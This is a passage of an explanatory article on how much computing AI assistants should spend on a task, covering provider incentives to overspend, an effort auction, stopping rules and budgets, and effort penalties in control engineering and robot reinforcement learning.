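| Provider 2, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

Provider 1 wins the user at either level, because Provider 2 can offer at most 38 cents of value. Provider 1 chooses the high level because it makes four times the profit it would make at the low level. The extra 20 points of accuracy are worth 40 cents to the user, but they cost 75 cents to produce and add 94 cents to the price. Economists measure this kind of waste with the "price of anarchy", which is the best possible joint gain divided by the joint gain the market produces. Here it is 1.15/0.80, or about 1.44.

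To see how large the effect might be with real models, Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated markets using the measured accuracy and token use of twelve small open models. Nine were Llama and Qwen models without built-in reasoning. In the main test, each of these could generate one to 64 answers to a school mathematics problem and submit the one a scoring model ranked highest. The other three were reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers sorted these models' answers into five levels by length. They took token prices from public listings and again assumed a 25% margin.

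The price of anarchy was 1.19 in the market with nine models, so that market lost about 16% of the possible joint gain. In the market with three reasoning models, the inefficiency was about 0.6%. This is good evidence that competition doesn't remove the incentive to overspend, but it doesn't show how much money real customers waste, because the loss varied widely between the two markets and neither included a commercial frontier model.

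Each simulated question was also worth less than a cent to the user, so a little extra computing could cost more than it was worth. The researchers report qualitatively similar results for other datasets, margins and values placed on accuracy, but a contract review could justify far more work than a school problem.

The biggest difference between the model and today's market may be who chooses θ. In the model the provider chooses it, whereas many developers now pick an effort level themselves. This leaves less room for this kind of excess, but some remains because the provider decides how much reasoning each level involves and can change it, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5.

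### Selling effort by auction

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose replacing payment for computing with an auction in which providers bid for the user's task. With the two providers above, the auction would work as follows.

1. The user gives an independent platform a small set of queries typical of the task, and each provider uses them to estimate how well its model would do.
2. Each provider chooses a level of computing and bids a quality and a price. Provider 1 bids quality worth $1.40 for 25 cents. Provider 2 bids quality worth $1.00 for 50 cents.
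3. The platform subtracts price from quality, which gives $1.15 for Provider 1 and 50 cents for Provider 2, and awards the task to Provider 1.
4. The user pays the winner's quality minus the runner-up's value: $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90.

Both providers bid their low level at cost because no other bid would earn them more. Provider 1's payment doesn't depend on the price it bids, so asking for more would only risk losing the job. It also wouldn't gain by switching to the high level. The value of its quality would rise to $1.80 and its payment to $1.30, but after paying $1 for the computing it would keep 30 cents instead of 65. Under this rule the provider collects the full value of any improvement and pays its full cost, so it stops adding computing where a sensible user would want it to.

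The auction maximises the joint gain, but the user may get little of it. In this example, the user pays 90 cents for an answer that cost 25 cents to generate and is left with 50 cents of value, slightly less than the 55 cents from the wasteful market. Provider 1 keeps the rest of the gain because its only rival is weak. If a third provider could offer $1.05 of value, the user would pay 35 cents and keep $1.05.

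The simulation results depend on competition in the same way. Among the nine closely matched models, the auction cut the number of answers generated per question from 16 to two. Users' value rose by 29% and providers' profit fell by 28%. With the three reasoning models, one of which was better than its rivals at every level, users' value rose by only 2.8% while providers' profit tripled. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that bidders might collude and that providers who stand to lose may not want to join, though they suggest that a platform with enough users could attract those providers.

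This assumes that somebody can measure quality. Otherwise, Provider 2 could overstate its quality to win. In an extended version of the auction, the platform checks a sample of the winner's work and bases the payment on the measured quality. If Provider 2 won by claiming quality worth $2.00 but delivered its usual $1.00, its payment would be $1.00 − $1.15 = −$0.15. It would owe the user 15 cents, in addition to the 50 cents it spent on computing.

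The platform's measurements need only be right on average, but everyone must agree on what to measure. That is feasible for code with good tests but much harder for advice on a lease or a contract, where nobody may know the right answer without redoing the whole job. The auction therefore works best where buyers could already check most of what they bought, and helps least with credence goods, where the problems are worst. It also treats all users as valuing quality equally, though one tenant may have far more at stake than another.

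### What a lawyer leaves to the client

Lawyers also sell effort that their clients can't easily judge. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which most US states follow in some form, the client decides the objectives and the lawyer must consult the client about the means. According to the official commentary, clients usually defer to their lawyers on technical matters, and lawyers usually defer to their clients on expense. Fees must be reasonable given factors such as the labour required, the difficulty of the work and the amount at stake.

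Under the commentary, a lawyer who bills by the hour shouldn't exploit the arrangement by using wasteful procedures. A lawyer also shouldn't accept terms that might lead them to cut the work improperly short. In particular, a lawyer shouldn't agree to work only up to a stated amount when the client will foreseeably need more, unless the lawyer first explains this properly. A developer who caps a contract tool at ten clauses without telling anyone would not meet that standard.

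The comparison supports letting the client decide the aim and the expense while the expert decides the technique, much as OpenAI's scope of work does. It is less helpful on enforcement. A lawyer owes loyalty to the client and can lose their licence, whereas an assistant also takes instructions from a developer and a provider whose interests may differ from the user's. Because a model has no licence to lose, the companies have to bear the duties to charge reasonably and to explain limits.

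The table below assigns each decision to the party with the best information about it, unless that party's own costs would distort the choice. Whoever decides should tell the others what they need to know and can't see.

| Decision | Party best placed | What that party must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| What the work is for and how much a mistake would matter | User | The stakes, the deadline and whether anyone else will check the work |
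| The most a job may cost | Whoever pays, usually the developer or the user | If it is the developer, any limit that could leave the user's job incomplete |
| The usual effort level in a product | Developer, after testing it on the product's own tasks | The level chosen and what a higher one would add |
| What each effort level means | Provider | How quality and cost change between levels, and any later change to a level |
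| How to share out scarce computing | Provider | When heavy demand has reduced the effort a customer gets |
| How to spend effort within the limit | Model | What it checked and what it left out |
| Whether to exceed the limit | Whoever set it, when the model asks | The model must first give the likely cost and benefit of going on, and how unsure it is |

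## Writing the trade-off down as a rule

Whoever sets the limit on a job has to state it in a form that a model, or the software around it, can follow. An instruction like "Get it right but don't waste money" leaves every difficult decision to the model. The table shows four forms that are more precise, applied to a contract review.

| Form | Example | What its writer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Price of effort | Keep working while another dollar of effort adds more than a dollar of value | What a correct review is worth and how much further work would improve it |
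| Budget | Spend at most $3 | Roughly what a good review costs |
| Quality floor | Find at least 90% of the serious problems, as cheaply as possible | How to measure quality |
| Instruction in words | Read every clause, and reread any that limits liability | How the model will interpret the words |

A price of effort is the most general form, and it gives a standard for judging the others.

### The stopping rule

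Let *V* be the value of a correct result and *p*(*x*) the chance of getting one after spending *x* dollars on computing. Let λ be the price of effort, here the full cost of each of those dollars. It is 1 if money is the only cost, and more if somebody is also waiting. The expected net value of the job is

*V* *p*(*x*) − λ*x*

*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) uses the same form to train a program that decides when a model should stop reasoning. The score is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus λ times the token cost.

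Spending a further amount *d* adds *V*[*p*(*x* + *d*) − *p*(*x*)] to the expected value of the result and λ*d* to the cost. So the assistant should continue while the expected gain from the next step exceeds its cost. Past spending doesn't affect this comparison, so an assistant that has already spent $10 should spend another dollar only if the expected gain is worth more than that dollar.

Suppose the chance of success is

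*p*(*x*) = 0.95(1 − e^(−*x*/2))

The early dollars help most, and no amount of money raises the chance to 95%. On a task worth $40, the first dollar takes the chance from zero to 37%, which is worth $14.95. The sixth dollar adds 3.1 percentage points, worth $1.23, and the seventh adds 1.9 points, worth 74 cents. An assistant that spends in whole dollars should therefore stop after six. If it can spend in tiny steps, it should stop where the gain per extra dollar has fallen to exactly λ:

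*V* × 0.475 e^(−*x*/2) = λ, so *x* = 2 ln(0.475 *V*/λ)

| Value of the task | Full cost per dollar of computing | Best spend | Chance of success | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $1 | $5.89 | 90% | $30.11 |
| $4 | $1 | $1.28 | 45% | $0.52 |
| $40 | $4 | $3.12 | 75% | $17.53 |
| $4 | $4 | Nothing | 0% | $0 |

A task worth ten times as much justifies only 4.6 times the spending, because each doubling of the value adds the same $1.39 to the best amount to spend. In the third row, each dollar of computing also causes a delay that costs somebody $3, so the assistant should stop at $3.12. If it ignored the delay and spent $5.89, the net value would fall to $12.44. The $4 task isn't worth starting with that delay, since even the first cent of computing returns less than half its full cost.

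The idea is much older than language models. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits Matheson and I. J. Good with independently proposing in 1968 that a computer should choose its calculations by how much each would improve the final decision. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) examines how delay affects that choice. In one example, a program in an intensive-care unit estimates the probability that a patient with breathing trouble has a condition that is costly to treat. The estimate grows more precise as the program runs, but the patient is getting worse. Horvitz multiplied the value of the estimate by a factor that falls with time, and the product peaks while the estimate could still become more precise. If the patient's oxygen drops, the factor falls faster, and a cruder method that produces something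 useful sooner becomes the better choice.

*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) solves the case where an answer is worth 1 − e^(−*kt*) after *t* seconds and each second of delay subtracts *c* from that value. The value curve has the same shape as the one in the worked example. The best time to stop is ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*, which is 9.16 seconds when *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04. Doubling *c* reduces the best stopping time to 2.23 seconds and the net value from 0.23 to 0.02.

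The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea a more general form, the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. An agent should stop computing and act when no computation has a positive value.

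### Looking beyond the next step

That definition covers everything that might follow the next computation, which is usually too much to calculate. Russell and Wefald therefore valued each computation as if it were the last in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). They showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general, but their Othello program still soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) makes the same assumption.

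The shortcut does no harm in the worked example, where each dollar adds less than the one before. It fails when steps are valuable only in combination. Suppose an assistant is about to advise a tenant to stay in a flat, and would change that advice only if it found two separate pieces of contrary evidence. Each search costs 50 cents. There is a 20% chance that two searches would both find such evidence, and the new advice would then save the tenant $30. Together the searches are worth $6 and cost at most $1. But the first search can't change the advice by itself, so an assistant that looks only one step ahead values it at nothing and doesn't search.

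Hay and colleagues give this as the reason one-step rules tend to stop too early. They also prove that whenever a one-step rule continues computing, the best possible policy would too, so the rule never stops too late. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent needs a complete set of tools for a task, so adding a tool is worth nothing unless it completes the set.

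One remedy is to value several steps together. An assistant should continue if any plan of further steps, such as reading the lease and then the local tenancy law, would gain more than it costs. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) calculates the best policy by working backwards from the last step allowed. At each point, it compares the cost of escalating with the expected cost of continuing, which accounts for the chance that the next token resolves the question at little cost.

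Hay and colleagues also found a limit on how much deliberation is worthwhile. If knowing the right answer would be worth $10 more than acting now, and each check costs 50 cents, the best policy runs at most 20 checks on average. A single run can take more if the evidence stays evenly balanced.

### The cost of deciding how long to think

Deciding whether to continue also takes computation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. A program could then reason about how long to spend on that choice, and so on indefinitely. Horvitz accepted that designers would have to limit such reasoning using experience or rules of thumb.

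The practical answer is to do most of the deciding in advance. In Horvitz and Breese's example, a formula prepared beforehand gave the stopping time in a fixed hundredth of a second. Russell and Subramanian proposed looking for the best program for a given machine and range of tasks, instead of the best computation for each decision. A developer can similarly study past jobs and give the model a simple rule. Separate software can also do the predicting, as *GainCtrl* (Zhao, Cai and Sun, 2026) showed.

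### How each form fails

A rule for weighing effort against benefit is only as good as the estimates it uses. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models working on puzzles, searches, software faults and warehouse management, then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to spend, or whether the task had become impossible. In all four settings, every model underestimated the remaining spending more often than it overestimated it. In runs that ended in failure, the models still mostly predicted success after 60% of the spending, and mostly predicted failure only in the last fifth. An agent that always believes it is nearly finished will keep judging further spending worthwhile. The estimates were still of some use, since stopping whenever a model declared a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered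 the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

A budget limits the damage from such optimism, but it doesn't reflect what a job is worth. In the worked example, an assistant with a $3 cap has to stop work on the $40 task while further spending still returns $4.24 per dollar. If it spends the whole $3 on the $4 task, it continues until the return has dropped to 42 cents per dollar. Economists call this return the shadow price of a budget. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, calculated it for a chain of agents that share a fixed number of tokens. In their model, the best split gives more tokens to agents that improve slowly, until the last token given to each agent raises its reliability by the same proportion. A shared budget therefore works better than an equal allowance for each agent.

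Measuring tokens per success can also make a cap look better than it is. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had a small open model repair 136 short programs, four times each. Without a cap, it fixed 73.5% and used 10,088 tokens per run. With a cap that allowed roughly two attempts, it fixed 53.5% and used 630. The cap cut tokens per successful repair about twelvefold. But the uncapped model fixed 20 more programs in every hundred for about 9,500 more tokens per run, or some 47,000 tokens per additional repair. At $5 per million tokens, each additional repair would cost 24 cents, so the cap would lose money if a repair were worth more than that.

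Telling the model about the cap didn't help. It fixed 57.9% of the programs when told its budget and 60.7% when given an irrelevant sentence of similar length under the same cap, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic's *Task budgets* offers a running countdown that should help Claude set priorities and finish gracefully. Nabi and colleagues also tried a countdown, which had little effect, but their model had room for only two attempts and so had little to plan. Their result may not apply to larger models on long jobs.

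How the software enforces a cap also matters. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, describes an Anthropic spending limit that pauses a session, so the customer can raise the limit and let the work continue. Some other systems check the cost only after each model call, and *Token Budgets* (2026) found that one of them typically overshot by the cost of the call that crossed the limit. A larger budget does not fix every failure. When *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) let agents run past a limit of five million tokens, some improved substantially, but many of the weak results had other causes.

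A quality floor prevents an assistant from saving effort in ways that create more work later, provided somebody can measure quality. In *Conformal Thinking* (2026), the user sets a tolerable error rate, and the method finds the stopping point that uses the least compute while staying within that limit on a set of trial problems. With only 50 trial problems, a stopping point that just met the limit often exceeded it on new ones, so the method adds a safety margin. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) similarly uses the rule that needs the least compute among those that pass a statistical test of their risk. Such tests cover problems like those in the trial set and provide little evidence about one unusual contract.

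A floor can also be set too high or too low. In the worked example, a 90% floor would make the assistant spend $5.89 on a task worth $4. On the $40 task, raising the floor from 90% to 94% would cost another $3.22 and add $1.60 of expected value. The assistant can't reach 95%, so if it followed a 95% floor literally, it would never stop. A 75% floor would be too low for the $40 task, because the assistant would stop after spending $3.12, when another $2.77 would have added $6 of expected value.

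Words can express things that are hard to quantify, such as which clauses matter most. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the outcome, with limits on searching and rules for checking, rather than giving long instructions about process. "Be thorough" is a poor instruction because nobody can tell whether the model has complied. Wording can also have effects unrelated to its meaning. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, the irrelevant sentence raised the repair rate by 7.2 points compared with no sentence. A developer who had compared the budget announcement only with no sentence would have seen a 4.4-point improvement and attributed it to the budget. Testing an instruction against a neutral sentence of the same length is safer.

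### When nobody has said what the task is worth

Users seldom say how much a task is worth to them, so the assistant has to estimate it. A rough estimate is usually good enough, because getting the order of magnitude right matters far more than getting the exact figure. The task in the worked example is worth $40. If the assistant valued it at $20, it would spend $4.50 and lose 61 cents of net value. If it valued the task at $80, it would lose 39 cents, but at $4 it would lose $13.39.

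The assistant can get that far by considering what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it in time. Suppose a mistake in a letter would cost $400, but a colleague will read the letter first and catch nine mistakes in ten. The expected loss from a mistake is then $40. If the letter goes straight to a customer, the expected loss is the full $400, and the best amount to spend on the same curve rises from $5.89 to $10.49. Payments and permanent deletions are like the unreviewed letter, even when the user asks for them casually.

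When the context leaves a task's value very uncertain, the assistant can ask the user. A question is worth asking if the answer could improve the plan by enough to cover the cost of the user's time. For example, if a task is equally likely to be worth $4 or $40, an assistant that doesn't ask does best to treat it as a $22 task and spend $4.69, for an expected net value of $14.21. Knowing the true value would raise that average to $15.31, so the answer is worth about $1.10. That covers just over two minutes of the user's time at $30 an hour, but only 13 seconds of a lawyer's at $300. If the two possible values were $30 and $50, the answer would be worth six cents, because the assistant would do nearly the same work either way.

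Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied this calculation to questions about what the user wants. Their agent estimates how much better its best action would be after each possible answer, weights the answers by probability and subtracts a penalty for asking. Many systems ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold, which ignores the stakes. Confidence of 80% may be enough in a guessing game but far too little for a diagnosis. In tests on guessing, diagnosis, flights and shopping, the calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it considers one question at a time, so it can undervalue a question that leads to a useful follow-up. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) discusses this possibility.

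A question takes more of the user's time than answering it does. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate costs to the interruption, the answer and the wait, and compares them with the cost of searching existing records for the same information. In one example, an answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. The agent should ask at once if the interruption costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8. An agent may have reason to ask sooner if it has other work to do. If it still has to calculate import costs, for example, it can ask the manager about delivery times and carry on while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it may be better off checking old orders first.

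Asking more questions often brings diminishing returns. When *LHAW* (2026) removed details from software tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 22 points higher if it could ask questions. It asked more than any other model in all three types of task, but gained the least per question in two of them. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of its attempts at office tasks and gained the most per question.

Instead of asking the user first, the assistant can produce a first version. In the $4-or-$40 case, it could do $1.28 of work, deliver the result and offer to continue. If the user accepts, it spends the remaining $4.61, and the only extra burden is the time the user spends reading the draft and waiting again. This works well for a speech or a chart, because the user can see its faults. With a lease, the assistant also has to say which parts it hasn't read when it offers to continue.

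### A sample specification

A good specification can combine all four forms. It can use the price for ordinary decisions, the floor for facts that have to be right, the budget to limit the damage from bad estimates, and words for the rest. The numbers could go in OpenAI's scope record.

In this example, a housing association wants to know which grants would help it replace the gas boilers in 40 flats. A bad recommendation would waste about $400 of staff time, but the finance officer will check the report and should catch nine mistakes in ten. The amounts assume the same curve as the worked example.

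1. Find the grants that a housing association can use to replace gas boilers in 40 flats, and recommend which to apply for. The finance officer will check your report on Thursday, and the board meets on Friday.
2. Treat a correct recommendation as worth $40. Nobody is waiting for it today, so count only the cost of computing and searches.
3. Confirm every amount, deadline and eligibility condition behind the recommendation on the awarding body's own website. Don't skip this to save money. If you can't confirm something, mark it as unconfirmed.
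4. Stop looking for more grants when three different searches in a row have found nothing that would change the recommendation. One fruitless search isn't enough.
5. Expect to spend about $6, and keep $1 of that for writing the report. The platform will pause the job at $10. If you expect to need more, explain before you reach the limit what the extra work would cost, what it might change and how sure you are.
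6. A question takes about two minutes of the finance officer's time, which costs $2. Look in the association's files first if a quick search might answer it. Ask only if the answer could change the recommendation and is worth more than $2. Send your questions together, as early as you can, and work on other parts while you wait.
7. Put the recommendation in the first 200 words. After it, list the grants you ruled out, with reasons, and anything you didn't check.

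## What robotics has learned from penalising actions

Engineers who design controllers for aircraft, chemical plants and robots were penalising machines for every movement long before language models existed. The housing association's specification penalises an assistant for computing in much the same way, and the engineers have already learned what happens when the penalty is set wrongly.

### A formula for the price of effort

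Suppose a cart stands at a distance *x* from a mark, and a controller can set its speed, *u*. The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design in control engineering, adds up two charges over time, one for being away from the mark and one for moving:

total cost = ∫ (*q x*² + *r u*²) d*t*

The designer chooses *q* and *r*, and the rule with the lowest total cost is

*u* = −√(*q*/*r*) *x*

The cart therefore heads for the mark at a speed proportional to its distance. To see where the square root comes from, let the speed be *k* times the distance. Starting from *x*₀, the distance shrinks as *x*₀e^(−*kt*), and the total cost is *x*₀²(*q*/*k* + *rk*)/2. A larger *k* reduces the first term and increases the second, and the sum is smallest when *k* = √(*q*/*r*). Lecture notes from the University of Texas at Arlington solve the general case with the Riccati equation. They point out that the designer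 can calculate the total cost from the starting position before switching the controller on.

With *q* = 1 and *r* = 1, a cart one metre from the mark sets off at 1 metre per second and covers 63% of the distance in the first second. If the designer raises *r*, the penalty on effort, to 100, the cart responds ten times more slowly, setting off at 10 centimetres per second and taking ten seconds to get as far. Raising *r* never stops the cart from moving, because the penalty depends on the square of the speed, so very slow movement adds almost nothing to it. Slides from the Technion, an Israeli university, call this kind of design "the art of tradeoffs", since a faster response needs more effort.

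Few people could say offhand whether *r* should be 1 or 100. Bryson's rule, which Hespanha describes in a textbook on linear systems as a simple choice of weights, starts from the largest acceptable error and the largest acceptable effort. The weight *q* is 1 divided by the square of that error, and *r* is 1 divided by the square of that effort. If the cart may stray 0.1 metres and travel at 0.5 metres per second, *q* is 100 and *r* is 4, so *k* is 5. The cart then reaches its largest acceptable speed at the largest acceptable error. Course notes from syscop, a control laboratory in Freiburg, use such weights as a starting point. The engineer simulates the controller, compares the result with the specification and changes the weights until the behaviour is right.

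### Penalties in learned movement

No such formula covers a robot that has to walk over rough ground, so researchers often train its controller by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to increase that reward. An action penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward for each action or unit of effort.

Without a penalty on effort, a program can waste a great deal of it. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained programs to balance a pole on a moving cart. A program trained with no penalty on force switched rapidly between pushing hard left and hard right. Once the pole was up, it used about 110 times as much force as a program trained to use force sparingly, though both scored almost perfectly. On a real machine, such switching would waste energy and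 wear out the motors.

The standard tests for learned movement include a penalty by default. Many run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* describes a two-dimensional animal with six powered joints, each of which can apply a torque (a turning force) between −1 and 1. At each step, the animal earns

reward = forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the six squared torques)

Full torque at every joint incurs a penalty of 0.6 per step, so an animal using it must run faster than 0.6 metres per second for its reward to exceed the penalty. Standing still incurs no penalty. Another version, *mo-halfcheetah*, reports speed and effort separately so that researchers can try other weightings.

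Researchers often train walking robots with several penalties at once. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper on four-legged robots, penalises joint torques, accelerations, changes in joint targets and collisions. *Learning Velocity-based Humanoid Locomotion* (2024) gives a reward of up to 3 per step for matching the commanded speed and subtracts 0.01 times the squared change between consecutive actions, which discourages jerky motion. *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data* (2024) applies a steadily rising penalty only to torque beyond a joint's limits.

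These weights can't be compared directly, because one multiplies a torque and another a change in position. A weight that suits one machine may be wrong for another. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, a guide from the Farama Foundation, recommends starting with no control cost and increasing it as needed. Its example for a robot called ANYmal uses a weight of 0.001.

### Charging for every step

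Penalising actions can also help a program learn. Suppose the designer of an agent searching for the exit of an unfamiliar maze can either give it a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing before, or a penalty of 1 for every step until it gets there. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalising each step makes the search tractable for simple learning methods. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) explains that learning time can grow exponentially with the size of the maze if the agent is rewarded only at the exit, but stays within a polynomial bound if each step is penalised.

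The algorithm in their earlier paper, *Exploration with and without a Map*, shows why. The agent keeps an estimate for every action in every place, starting at zero, and always picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it replaces that action's estimate with −1 plus the best estimate available in the new place. If the agent goes left at a junction and reaches a dead end, the estimate for "left" drops to −1. The estimate for "right" is still zero, so the agent goes right when it returns. If the agent were rewarded only for reaching the exit, both estimates would stay at zero and it might go left again and again.

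Koenig and Simmons also compared the simple learner with an agent that draws a map as it explores. The mapping agent never needs more steps, but it has to compute more between them. In a 101-place maze built to show the difference, the simple learner can need 62,475 steps, while the mapping agent needs at most 3,974.

In these mazes, the agent can stop the penalties only by finding the exit. If it could also give up, it would do so whenever it expected the penalties for reaching the exit to outweigh the value of getting there. Designers therefore often combine the penalty with a reward for success. *GLST* (2026), a system for robots that must find several targets in turn, applies a constant penalty at each step to discourage idling and detours, and gives a bonus for reaching each target.

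### Natural gaits from an energy penalty

Penalising energy use led a four-legged robot to develop different gaits at different speeds. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, rewarded a simulated robot for moving at a target speed and staying up, and subtracted 0.04 from the reward per unit of estimated power. They did not specify how it should place its feet. It learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5, and the real robot reproduced all three gaits. Sheep and horses switch gaits at similar speeds once size is taken into account.

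In simulation, the learned walk used 30.7 units of energy per metre, compared with 87.0 for a conventional controller that didn't optimise for energy. The trot used 41.2 compared with 77.2, but the bounce saved only about 3%. When Fu and colleagues removed the energy penalty, the robot tapped its feet rapidly, which could burn out real motors. The energy penalty alone also reduced five things that other designers penalise separately, including foot slip and joint speed.

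The penalty produced these gaits when the robots trained on slightly uneven ground, but on flat ground the same penalty led to tilted, unstable gaits. When the researchers trained one controller for all speeds at once, it learned to walk and trot but not to bounce. They had to train three separate controllers and have the combined one imitate them early in its training.

### The robot that stands still

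Fu and colleagues' robot spent part of its training standing motionless because of how its reward was calculated. At a target of 0.9 metres per second, the robot receives a survival bonus of 18 per step and loses 20 for each metre per second by which it misses the target. If it stands still, it loses 18, which cancels the bonus and leaves zero. If it thrashes about without getting anywhere, it also loses an energy penalty. A good trot would earn 18 minus the energy penalty, but an untrained robot can't trot, and learning to do so requires many coordinated changes. Using less energy raises its reward immediately. The robot learned to stand by about round 500 of 15,000 and then began to move.

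A heavier penalty can leave a robot permanently standing still. Bohez and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to move at 0.5 metres per second or more. With fixed weights, the robot's reward was its speed, counted only up to the target, minus the weight times its power use. The last row shows a weight that adjusted itself during training, by a method explained below.

| Weight on power | Speed reached (metres per second) | Power used (watts) |
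|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0 | 61 |
| 0.001 | 0.63 | 251 |
| 0.0003 | 0.63 | 333 |
| 0.0001 | 0.76 | 808 |
| Self-adjusting | 0.55 | 143 |

The results were more extreme when the researchers removed the cap on the reward for speed. The robot stood still at a penalty weight of 0.003 and ran at full speed, about 1.25 metres per second, at 0.001. None of the fixed weights they tried produced a moderate speed.

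Even at the heaviest weight, the robot could have scored higher by moving than by standing still. Standing still scored 0 − 0.003 × 61, or about −0.18 per step, while the gait in the last row would have scored about 0.5 − 0.003 × 143 = 0.07. The robot settled on standing still, which was better than moving clumsily, and never found the better gait. But when the target was only 0.1 metres per second, standing still was the better choice. It scored −0.11, while the self-adjusting version used 127 watts and would have scored about −0.28 at the same weight.

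A designer who sees a motionless robot therefore needs to know whether moving well would bring more total reward than staying still, once the penalty for acting is subtracted. If it would, the robot needs help learning to move well. If not, the penalty is too high for the task, and more training won't help.

### Raising the penalty gradually

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, faced the same difficulty with ANYmal, a robot the size of a medium dog. Low penalties on torque and joint speed gave unnatural movement, and high ones gave a robot that stood still. They started with low penalties and raised them as training went on. A factor *k* multiplied every charge except those for failing at the task itself. It started at 0.3, and after each round of training they updated it by

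*k* ← *k*^0.997

This raises *k* to 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000, so the robot learns to move before it has to move efficiently. Hwangbo and colleagues advise starting with a value low enough that the robot doesn't just stand still, which a designer can check within the first hundred rounds.

On the real robot, the trained controller used an average of 78.1 watts while following random commands, compared with 97.3 watts for the best existing controller. Its average speed error was also lower, at 0.143 metres per second instead of 0.231. The existing controller was designed by hand, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the gradual penalty. The designer still has to choose the final weights, and tuning the walking controllers took about two days.

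### Weights that adjust themselves

The designer can instead state a limit and let the training process find the weight. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots to earn as much reward as possible while using no more than 25% torque on average. If *C* is the torque the robot uses, *d* is the limit and η is a small step size, the price of effort changes by the rule

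λ ← max(0, λ + η(*C* − *d*))

With η = 0.1, a robot using 35% torque raises λ by 0.01 at each update, and one using 20% lowers it by 0.005. λ stops changing when the robot is at the limit. The robot has to learn faster than λ changes, so it has time to respond to each new value.

The table gives the reward each robot earned, with its torque use in brackets.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed λ of 0.1 | Self-adjusting λ |
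|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,989.5 (37.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | 1,547.1 (26.7%) |
| Hopper | 2,610.7 (31.5%) | 865.9 (15.7%) | 1,138.5 (26.0%) |
| Swimmer | 94.4 (30.4%) | 16.5 (32.8%) | 72.7 (24.0%) |
| Ant | 1,313.1 (36.7%) | 1,012.2 (16.6%) | 1,031.5 (15.2%) |
| Humanoid | 617.1 (28.6%) | 1,151.8 (28.5%) | 606.1 (24.3%) |
| Walker2d | 3,364.1 (24.6%) | 823.5 (13.6%) | 591.6 (25.2%) |

The same fixed penalty that kept HalfCheetah from making progress nearly doubled Humanoid's reward. The self-adjusting penalty brought every robot within the limit or close to it, but sometimes greatly reduced the reward. Walker2d met the limit with no penalty and got almost six times the reward it got with the self-adjusting one. Tessler and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that their method ends with a robot that stays within the limit, but even a robot that applies no torque does that, and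 they don't prove that the method finds the best such robot.

Bohez and colleagues turned the problem round. They set a floor on speed and minimised power, so standing still no longer counted as a solution. Their method maximises μ × speed − power, where μ is the weight on speed, and changes μ by what amounts to

μ ← max(0, μ + η(target speed − actual speed))

μ rises while the robot is below its target speed, so power use hardly matters until the robot passes the target and μ begins to fall. The relative weight on effort, 1/μ, starts low and rises as the robot improves, like Hwangbo and colleagues' gradual penalty but without a fixed timetable. At the 0.5 target, the robot used 43% less power than with the best fixed weight. Part of that saving came from moving more slowly, because the robot overshot the target by less.

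A minimum score tends to become the target. In another of their tests, a simulated humanoid had to walk with a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. It scored 0.903 once it was under way, compared with 0.984 for a version with no penalty on effort. A robot can also meet the minimum on average while falling short for stretches. With a single μ, the Minitaur swung between too slow and too fast during training, so Bohez and colleagues let μ vary with the robot's situation and applied the minimum at every step.

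According to *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021), automatic adjustment still requires the user to choose λ's starting value, which is crucial to performance. The basic method remains in common use, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same alternation between improving the behaviour and updating λ.

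### How far the lessons apply to assistants

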